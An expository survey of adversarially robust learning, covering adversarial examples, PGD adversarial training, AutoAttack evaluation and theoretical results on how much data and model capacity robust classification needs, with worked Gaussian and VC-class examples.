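# Adversarially robust learning: how much data it needs and what it costs in accuracy

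## Standard error, robust error and adversarial training

Adversarially robust learning is the study of how to train classifiers that stay correct when an adversary makes small changes to their inputs. A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to an input, such as a photograph. Neural networks that label almost every ordinary test photograph correctly can mislabel altered copies that a person can't tell from the originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and many have since studied how to make classifiers resist them and how much accuracy is lost in doing so.

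These difficulties also matter for reward models, which predict human judgements and serve as a proxy for what people want. Developers train other systems to raise a reward model's score, and that training can produce outputs where the score is wrong, much as an adversary's search finds images that a classifier mislabels. If staying accurate under such a search takes far more data or a far larger model, a proxy that passes ordinary tests may still be unsafe to optimize.

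### Two kinds of error

Let x be an input with d coordinates (for an image, its pixel values), y its correct label and f a classifier. Pairs (x, y) come from a distribution that the learner sees only through examples. The standard error of f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input:

standard error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The perturbation set U(x) contains the altered versions of x that the adversary may choose from. The robust error is the probability that at least one of them fools the classifier:

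robust error = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x) ]

Standard accuracy is one minus standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. An example counts toward robust error if the model misclassifies even one x′ in U(x). U(x) normally includes x itself, in which case robust error is at least as high as standard error.

Most work uses one of two perturbation sets. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε, so the adversary may change all pixels at once, each by a little. The ℓ2 ball contains every x′ within straight-line distance ε of x, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets the radius at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with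 pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. These radii come from earlier work, which chose them small enough that the true label should not change. A classifier must resist such small changes to be robust in any broader sense, but that is not sufficient, because a slight rotation of the picture can lie far outside both balls.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, simple arithmetic gives the effect of the worst perturbation. Take labels +1 and −1 and let f(x) be the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An adversary confined to the ℓ∞ ball does the most damage by moving every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction hurts, and moving coordinate i lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Adding up over the coordinates gives

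worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (Against an ℓ2 adversary the loss is ε times the ordinary length of w.)

Suppose w = (2, −1, 1), b = 0, x = (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and y = +1. The margin is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and ‖w‖₁ = 4. With ε = 0.25, the adversary reduces the margin by 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, and the classifier is still right. With ε = 0.4, the adversary reduces it by 1.6, and the prediction flips.

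The amount subtracted from the margin grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves further. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If each weight has size 0.1, an adversary with ε = 0.25 reduces the margin by 19.6, whereas random changes of +0.25 or −0.25 to every pixel mostly cancel and typically shift the margin by about 0.7. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens on MNIST. Its error was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25, which people can still read.

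They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly around a typical input. That view led to an attack that takes little computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss (the penalty that training tries to lower) with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This single step is the worst-case perturbation for the linear classifier and an approximation of it for a deep network.

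### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train on the adversary's inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min–max problem. With θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, the aim is to

minimize over θ the average of [ max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. For the inner part Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps. For an ℓ∞ ball it runs as follows:

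1. Start from a random point x′ in the ball around the training input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′ with respect to the input.
3. Move each coordinate of x′ by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: clip any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its value in x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update θ to lower the loss at the final x′.

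On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, measured on the 0–255 pixel scale.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. As a check, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The team therefore conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

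Weaker substitutes for the inner maximization do badly. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with random noise of the same size as FGSM perturbations, the networks misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD.

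### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound, because the definition covers every point in the perturbation set, while an attack tries only a few and can miss adversarial examples. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for very small networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Certification methods instead prove lower bounds, which are often far below the true robust accuracy.

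The upper bound can be very loose. Some networks produce such extreme scores that the computed gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the network's decisions, yet it makes the attack work again. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to catch failures of this sort without tuning by hand. It combines four attacks:

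- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero, while a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which fits the group's conjecture about PGD fairly well.

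RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence.

### Terms from learning theory

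Theorems about how much data robust learning needs usually concern a whole class of classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries in the plane, while experiments test particular networks.

The VC dimension v of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. Classifiers that label a number "yes" when it is above some threshold have v = 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no". Classifiers that split the plane with a straight line have v = 3.

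In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero robust error. Thresholds on the number line satisfy this if a gap wider than 2ε separates the two labels, because a threshold in the middle of the gap classifies every perturbed point correctly. If two points with opposite labels lie closer than 2ε, the adversary can move both to the same spot, and any classifier will be wrong about one of them. The agnostic setting makes no such assumption, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best member of the class. This setting would suit data in which 5% of the labels are random mistakes.

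A proper learner must output a member of the class, such as a single straight line. An improper learner may output a predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote of three lines, whose boundary can have corners. The standard proper learner is the robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which picks a member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. RERM is an idealized form of adversarial training that solves both the inner and outer problems exactly.

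Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) defines it as the smallest n for which some learning rule achieves, for every distribution, robust error of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. In the agnostic setting, α is instead the amount by which the learner's robust error may exceed that of the best member of the class.

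### Four separate questions

People discussing "the cost of robustness" often conflate whether robustness requires more data, lowers standard accuracy, requires a larger model or requires more computation. Any one of these can be true without implying the others.

How much more data robust learning needs than ordinary learning depends on whether the comparison covers all distributions or a single one. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that in the realizable setting an improper robust learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α examples, whatever the perturbation set. Ordinary learning needs the same order in the worst case. On a particular distribution, though, ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than in its worst case while robust learning does not, and robust learning can then need many more examples than ordinary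 learning.

For some distributions, the classifier with the lowest robust error has a higher standard error than the classifier with the lowest standard error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs one such distribution. More data cannot remove this gap, because it is between the best classifiers that exist for the distribution. In the paper's image experiments, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy with the full datasets but could raise it with few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. A drop in standard accuracy in one experiment may therefore come from the distribution, the training method or the amount of data.

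**Model size.** Mądry and colleagues found that small networks which could learn MNIST by ordinary training gave every image the same label after PGD training, while larger networks learned successfully. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related lower bound. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, and the inputs have dimension d, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit it without that requirement.

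The proof uses the fact that, under many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant K matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/K².

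von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, obtained the same nd for classifiers, with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary as the measure of robustness. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the bound to some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. All of this is about fitting noisy training labels, and robust error on new inputs is a different quantity. Bubeck and Sellke themselves point out that a learner could avoid the bound by stopping before it fits the noise.

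Adversarial training with seven steps of PGD takes eight gradient computations for each update of the network, where ordinary training takes one. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gave a lower bound on the number of runs needed by learners that run RERM repeatedly on chosen sets of examples and combine the results. For some classes of VC dimension v, any such learner that makes fewer than 2^(v+1) − 1 runs can fail, however many examples it has.

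## Two Gaussian classes: when robust learning needs far more data

For some data, a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input dimension. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes whose examples form overlapping clouds around two centres. The proof compares both kinds of learning on the same distribution, unlike bounds over all distributions, so the difference comes from the adversary alone.

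### The Gaussian model

An example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is a list of d numbers that the learner does not know and g is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. One class has its centre at θ and the other at −θ. Schmidt and colleagues gave θ length √d, so that a typical entry has size about 1, and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimension the noise in any one coordinate is then much larger than the signal, and a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

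One example is enough to learn a classifier with high standard accuracy. Given a single example (x, y), the learner sets w = yx and labels each new input by the sign of its inner product with w. If the constant in σ is small enough, this classifier's standard error is at most 1% with high probability.

Robust accuracy requires more examples. Against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε up to ¼, a learner that averages yx over its examples reaches 1% robust error once n is about 64ε²√d, which is 4√d at ε = ¼. If ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4), one example is still enough. The lower bound nearly matches. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that gives every input the same label already achieves ½, so this few examples are almost useless for robustness.

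The only obstacle is a shortage of data, because a robust classifier exists. Setting w = θ gives an average margin of d. The adversary can reduce this margin by at most εd, and the noise has a standard deviation of only σ√d.

### Where the square root comes from

Let w be the average of yx over n training examples. Multiplying by the label turns every example into θ plus noise, and averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √n:

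w = θ + (σ/√n)g.

On a new example, the margin y(w·x) has mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. The ℓ∞ adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁, as for any linear classifier. The noise left in w affects these quantities very differently when n is much smaller than σ²:

- w·θ stays close to d, because the noise has random signs and mostly cancels in the sum;
- ‖w‖₂ is about σ√(d/n);
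- ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n, because absolute values cannot cancel (0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian).

Classification error on unperturbed inputs is small when the mean margin, d, is several times the margin's standard deviation, σ²√(d/n). If σ = c·d^(1/4), the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is √n/c², which does not depend on d. When c is small, one training example is enough to make this error small.

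Robust error is small only if the margin also exceeds what the adversary can subtract from it, so d must exceed 0.8εdσ/√n. Therefore n must exceed 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d because σ² is of order √d. Every coordinate in which w is mostly noise helps the adversary but does little harm to ordinary accuracy.

### A worked example

With d = 10,000, entries of θ equal to +1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, one example gives w = θ + 5g. The margin on a new input averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(10,000 × 26) ≈ 2,550. The classifier makes a mistake only when noise pushes the margin more than 3.9 standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 0.004% of the time.

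The entries of w have an average absolute value of about 4.07, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700 and the adversary removes 0.25 × 40,700 ≈ 10,170 from the margin. That is slightly more than the average margin, so the robust error is about 53%. The table gives typical values as n grows; the exact figures vary a little with the training examples.

| Examples | Removed by the adversary | Average margin left | Standard deviation | Standard error | Robust error |
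|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,170 | −170 | 2,550 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 7,330 | 2,670 | 1,840 | below 1 in 10 million | 7% |
| 3 | 6,100 | 3,900 | 1,530 | below 1 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3,760 | 6,240 | 940 | below 1 in a billion | below 1 in a billion |

The rough formula 0.64ε²σ² puts the turning point at n = 1, as the table does. Ten examples are not many, but with σ and ε in the same proportions, the turning point would be at ten examples for d = 1,000,000 and at a hundred for d = 100,000,000.

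### Why the lower bound holds for every learner

The derivation above concerns one learner, which averages. To cover all of them, Schmidt and colleagues let θ itself be random, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and asked what any learner could know about it after n examples. The argument runs as follows:

1. Given the examples, the remaining uncertainty about θ is again Gaussian. Its centre μ′ is the average of yx, shrunk by the factor n/(σ² + n).
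2. As far as anyone can tell from the training data, a new positive example therefore comes from a Gaussian centred at μ′, and a new negative example from an identical Gaussian centred at −μ′.
3. If no entry of μ′ is larger than ε, the adversary may subtract μ′ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have exactly the same distribution, centred at zero.
4. Whatever regions a classifier assigns to the two labels, its error rates on two identical classes add up to one. Its average error is ½.

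The entries of μ′ have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), or about √n/σ when n is small, and the largest of the d entries is around √(2 log d) times that. All d entries are within ±ε if n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). The logarithm appears because the adversary has to cancel even the largest entry.

The argument allows the learner unlimited computing power and any kind of classifier. The adversary is quite weak. It applies one fixed shift per class without looking at the classifier, so the same shift works against any classifier trained on those examples. Researchers often see adversarial images made for one network fool another, and this simple model has the same property. The bound also applies without an adversary who alters individual inputs, because moving the two class centres by up to ε per coordinate between training and testing has the same effect.

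The proof counts only cases where the two classes become identical. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, also counted cases where the shifted classes still differ but overlap heavily. They found the exact lowest expected robust error for each n, which closes the logarithmic gap between the earlier bounds.

By their formula, the best possible learner has a robust error of 13% to 14% after one example when d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and θ is Gaussian. Averaging therefore accounts for part of the 53% in the worked example. A better learner drops the small entries of the average, because they add less to the margin than the adversary can remove through them. Even its 13% is thousands of times the standard error of 0.004%. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues is too loose to be useful at this size. In these proportions, it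 rules out learning from a single example only when d is in the millions.

### What prior knowledge could change

The lower bound is an average over the values θ might take. A learner with prior information about θ can do better, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested this as one reason the bound might not hold for real images. The architecture of convolutional networks, for instance, builds in some information about images. The noise in real images may also be much smaller than in the model, which would make robust classification easier.

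Training on earlier tasks does not automatically teach a model what it needs for robust prediction on a new one. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model is first adversarially trained on many two-class Gaussian tasks. It then receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and must classify a perturbed query without changing its weights. To come within the same fixed distance of the lowest possible error, it needs one example for ordinary prediction and on the order of √d for robust prediction.

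In Kumano's set-up, every new task has its class centres in a fresh random direction. The network can learn from earlier tasks how to turn examples into a robust classifier, but those tasks contain no information about where the new centres lie, so it needs examples from the new task to locate them.

### Binary inputs and thresholding

By 2018, adversarial training had produced networks with about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST against large ℓ∞ perturbations. Schmidt and colleagues suspected this was because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and built a second model to test the idea.

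In this Bernoulli model, θ and every input x are lists of d entries, each +1 or −1. The i-th entry of x equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where τ is a constant times d^(−1/4). As before, one example suffices for 1% standard error if the constant is large enough.

Linear classifiers again need more data for robust learning than for standard learning. If ε is below 3τ, a linear learner's robust error stays near ½ until n is of order ε²d, up to a logarithmic factor. Since ε is then at most of order d^(−1/4), this is at most about √d examples, much as in the Gaussian model. If ε is above 3τ, no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

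Thresholding the input before classifying it removes the problem. This step replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative. An adversary with ε < 1 can move a +1 down to 0.3, say, but cannot push it below zero, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The linear classifier learned from one example then has at most 1% robust error for every ε below 1.

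Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so each coordinate agrees with its class 60% of the time. After one example, the classifier w = yx has an average margin of 400 with a standard deviation of about 98, and it misclassifies about 0.002% of unperturbed inputs. Since ‖w‖₁ = 10,000, an adversary with ε = 0.04 can reduce the average margin to zero. Even the ideal linear classifier, w = θ, has an average margin of only 2,000 and loses all of it at ε = 0.2. With thresholding, a perturbation of ε = 0.99 has no effect.

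The two models are equally easy for ordinary learning but need very different amounts of data for robust learning, so the number of examples needed for standard accuracy is a poor guide to the number needed for robust accuracy. The type of classifier also matters. A linear classifier is as good as any other in the Gaussian model, but the Bernoulli model requires a non-linear one.

### Experiments on image datasets

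Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of photographed house numbers. They trained convolutional networks on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. They used PGD with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two for training, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. For each subset size and test attack strength, they kept the best result across several training attack strengths and network sizes.

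On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough for the curves to flatten. Standard accuracy there levelled off well before robust accuracy. But more data does not always shrink the gap between robust and standard models, and *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) examines cases where the gap grows.

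The clearest sign of a data shortage came from a wide residual network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-10. It classified almost every training image correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. The network was evidently large enough, and the attack used in training strong enough, to make it robust on the images it had seen, but this robustness generalized poorly to new images. On MNIST, robust accuracy was similar on training and test images.

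The team also tested the thresholding idea by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with fixed filters that push pixels towards black or white. These networks needed far fewer images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, the filters gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known at ε = 0.1. Adversarially trained MNIST networks tend to learn such filters on their own, but they need more data to do so. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

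These experiments fit the theory but do not prove a lower bound for images. All the networks were convolutional, and the curves for robust accuracy mostly reflect PGD training, so they show how much data that method needs. Other methods might need less. On MNIST, adding the filters was a single change to the architecture, and it sharply reduced the data needed. A comparable change for CIFAR-10 might exist that nobody had found.

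### How far the adversary can push the classes together

The Gaussian results above assume round clouds, a particular noise level and an ℓ∞ adversary. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) drops all three assumptions. The clouds may be stretched in any direction, the learner need not know their shape, and the perturbation set may be a ball in any norm.

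The adversary's best strategy is to push the two class centres, ±μ, towards each other. Suppose each class has unit variance in every direction, and let z be the allowed perturbation that brings μ closest to zero. Dan and colleagues call r = 2‖μ − z‖₂ the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. It is the distance between the centres after the push, and the lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds r/2. Without an adversary, z is zero and the ratio is the usual s = 2‖μ‖₂.

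Two problems with the same s can have very different r. Suppose the adversary may change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. If every entry of μ is 6/√d, the adversary can cancel them all, so no classifier does better than guessing. If μ = (6, 0, …, 0), the adversary can only reduce the 6 to 6 − 6/√d, which hardly matters when d is large. Without an adversary, the lowest error in both problems is about one in a billion.

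Once examples are plentiful, the amount by which a good learner's robust error exceeds the lowest possible value is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

up to smaller factors in r, and no learner can improve on this for all problems with the same r. The ordinary rate has s in place of r. The dimension enters both rates in the same way, so robust learning is slower by a factor of about e^((s² − r²)/8). For an ℓ2 adversary with ε below ‖μ‖₂, this factor is e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 4, it is about 2.6 for ε = 0.25 and about 400 for ε = 2.

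The gap depends mainly on the product of ε and ‖μ‖₂. If the product is bounded, robust learning is slower by at most a constant factor. If it grows like log d, the factor can be a power of d, and if it grows like d, the factor can be exponential in d. When the centres are very far apart, however, both errors may be negligible, and then even a large ratio between them has little practical meaning. With ‖μ‖₂ = 100 and ε = 50, for example, the robust rate contains the factor e^(−1250).

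These rates describe learning with many more examples than dimensions, whereas the √d result concerns learning with far fewer. Plain averaging does well enough with few examples, but as n grows, the average settles on μ, which gives the best ordinary classifier for round clouds but usually not the best robust one. Dan and colleagues instead estimate μ and the shape of the clouds, work out the adversary's best shift z, and base the classifier on what is left of μ after that shift. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, they made 49 entries of μ exactly as large as the adversary's budget. The adversary can erase those entries, but averaging still uses them, and its robust error levelled off above the optimum while the new method's error kept falling towards it.

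*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) extended the Gaussian analysis to three classes and to classes of unequal size. Some of the additional examples can be unlabelled, and Dan and colleagues cite several papers that use unlabelled data to meet the extra requirement.

### Well-separated classes

Gaussian classes always overlap a little. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) instead considers classes far enough apart that some classifier makes no robust errors. It shows that, for linear classifiers, the gap between the data needed for robust and standard learning disappears only if the classes are even farther apart than that.

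They first considered data that a linear classifier can separate robustly, but that no linear classifier could if the perturbations were any larger. For every learner and every sample size n, some distribution of this kind in dimension d gives an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n. On the same distribution, the standard learner that picks the boundary with the widest margin has an expected standard error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension. Robust learning therefore needs about d times as many examples. This holds for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and every norm in between.

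A two-dimensional example shows why. If the two classes lie exactly 2ε apart, only one straight line keeps a distance of ε from both. A slightly tilted line can still separate the classes with zero standard error, but the adversary can move some points near the edge across it. To find the right line, the learner needs examples close to the edge, and the number it needs grows with the dimension.

This gap has a different cause from the gap in the Gaussian rates, where robust learning is slower because the adversary raises the lowest achievable error. Here, the lowest achievable robust and standard errors are both zero, and the difficulty is finding the one boundary that is good enough.

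With some extra space between the classes, the amount of data needed can be independent of the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined adversarial training with the perceptron. Their algorithm goes through the training examples one at a time and finds the worst perturbation z of each input x. If the current weight vector w mislabels z, the algorithm adds yz to w, where y is the label of x.

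The guarantee depends on two distances, measured after enlarging each class to include all perturbed versions of its examples. D is the greatest straight-line distance between any two points in the enlarged classes, and γ is the distance from the best boundary to the nearest point. The expected robust error is at most of order (D/γ)²/n. Halving γ quadruples this bound, and the bound becomes useless as γ approaches zero, which is exactly the case where the lower bound of order d/n applies.

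The bound can still depend on the dimension d through D. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has a Euclidean diameter of 2ε√d, so D is at least that large. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound is independent of d only if the spare distance γ also grows like √d. That can happen when the classes differ by a fixed amount in a large share of their coordinates, but not when they differ in only a few.

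## Worst-case sample complexity for classes of finite VC dimension

The Gaussian and separated-data results each compare robust and ordinary learning on one kind of data. Learning theorists more often want a guarantee that holds for every distribution. They ask how many examples a learner needs to reach robust error α, given a class of VC dimension v. For ordinary learning, they have long known that about v/α examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and that the learner can pick any classifier in the class that fits the training set. The matching bound for robust learning dates only from 2026, and the learner that achieves it may have to train many classifiers and let them vote.

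### A class that defeats every proper learner

Picking the best-fitting member of the class works in ordinary learning because of uniform convergence. With enough examples, every member's training error is simultaneously close to its true error, so a member that does well in training will do well on new data. A finite VC dimension guarantees this for ordinary errors but not for robust ones. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues built a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails.

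The construction starts with m inputs whose correct label is +1, spaced so that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class has one classifier for each subset of these inputs. That classifier assigns −1 to exactly one point in the perturbation set of each input in the subset, and +1 to every other point in the space. No two classifiers share a −1 point.

This class has VC dimension 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only the first −1, but the construction never lets two classifiers label the same point −1. The robust errors can form many more patterns, because for any subset of the m inputs, some classifier makes robust errors on exactly that subset.

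To show that proper learners can fail, Montasser and colleagues used 3m inputs and kept only the classifiers that make robust errors on exactly m of them. The data are drawn uniformly from 2m of these inputs, and the learner is not told which. One classifier has all its −1 points near the m unused inputs, so its robust error is zero. A learner that has seen m examples can avoid classifiers that fail on them, but those examples don't show which of the other inputs are in use.

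When m = 1, there are three inputs and three classifiers, each failing on a different input. Suppose the learner sees the first input. RERM rules out the classifier that fails there and has to choose between the other two, neither of which fails on that input. One of them is perfect and the other fails on half of the data, so a guess has an expected robust error of ¼. For larger m, every proper learner still has an expected robust error of at least ¼ after m examples on some set of 2m inputs. Combining the classes for all m gives a single class that still has VC dimension 1, but for which no sample size is always enough for a proper learner.

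A majority vote of any three classifiers built for the same m avoids this problem. At most one of the three labels a given perturbed input −1, so the vote labels every perturbed input +1. The vote has zero robust error on all these distributions, but it is not in the class.

The adversary in this example is standard, since its perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius, but the class is contrived. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learners differ in this way on any class of practical interest, such as networks with a given architecture.

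### Upper bounds before 2026

Uniform convergence does hold for robust errors if the adversary has few options. Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour proved a bound for perturbation sets with at most k members, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the errors of a class can match a list of random signs. Montasser and colleagues point out that this bound implies that RERM succeeds with about v·k·log k/α² examples. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour later reduced this number to about v·log k/α in the realizable setting.

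For images, even log k is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an adversary with ε = 8 can set each to as many as 17 levels. So k can be as large as 17^3072 and log k about 8,700, which makes the better bound still thousands of times the ordinary one. Proper learners cannot always avoid this factor, because Montasser and colleagues' construction implies that they sometimes need at least about log k examples, even when the VC dimension is 1.

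Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, gave a bound that depends on the number of classifiers instead of k. If a finite list contains a robust classifier for every distribution that might arise, RERM over that list needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. This bound does not help proper learners in the example with 3m inputs, because the logarithm of the number of classifiers there is proportional to m.

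The improper learner of Montasser and colleagues works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. It runs RERM on many small subsets of the training set, each with about v examples. It then applies boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, until the classifiers' majority vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. The final vote depends on only a few training examples, and a classifier that a learner can rebuild from a few examples and that is right on all the others is usually right on new ones.

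How few depends on the dual VC dimension, v*, which reverses the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers that inputs can split into "yes" and "no" groups in every possible way. For example, with two thresholds on the number line, an input below both gets two "no" labels, an input above both gets two "yes" labels, and an input between them gets "yes" from the lower threshold and "no" from the higher one. No input gets the reverse, so v* = 1 for thresholds.

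The learner's vote depends on about v·v* examples, and its sample complexity is of order v·v*/α, up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers v* is about as large as v, but in general it can reach 2^(v+1) − 1, so for v = 10 the product v·v* can be as large as 20,470. The learner also needs on the order of n^v runs of RERM, or about 10^30 for v = 10 and 1,000 examples. Nobody knew whether a number of examples exponential in v was necessary.

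### Why a vote can be more robust than its members

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Montasser (August 2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri (September 2026) independently proved that bagging RERMs removes the exponential factor.

Suppose an input has 100 perturbations, and 100 RERMs trained on different resamples each misclassify exactly one of them, a different one for each RERM. Every RERM then makes a robust error on this input, but their majority vote is right everywhere because 99 of the 100 are right at each perturbation. To fool the vote, an adversary needs a perturbation that half of the classifiers get wrong, rather than one that a single classifier gets wrong.

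In symbols, let f_S be the RERM trained on a random training set S. The expected robust error of a single RERM is

average over (x, y) and S of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For the vote, what matters is

average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S of f_S(z) ≠ y ].

The 2019 construction shows that the robust error of a single robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) can stay above a constant however large the sample size n is. Montasser proved that the robust error of a majority vote over RERMs shrinks like v/n, up to at most a logarithmic factor.

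The reason is that the adversary in the vote's expression picks z without knowing S. If we fix one perturbation for each input and move every input there, the moved data form an ordinary learning problem, on which the class still has VC dimension at most v. Each RERM is right on all its moved training examples, because it is right on every perturbation of the originals. Ordinary learning theory then bounds how often the RERMs err on new inputs after the move, for every choice of fixed perturbations, including the worst.

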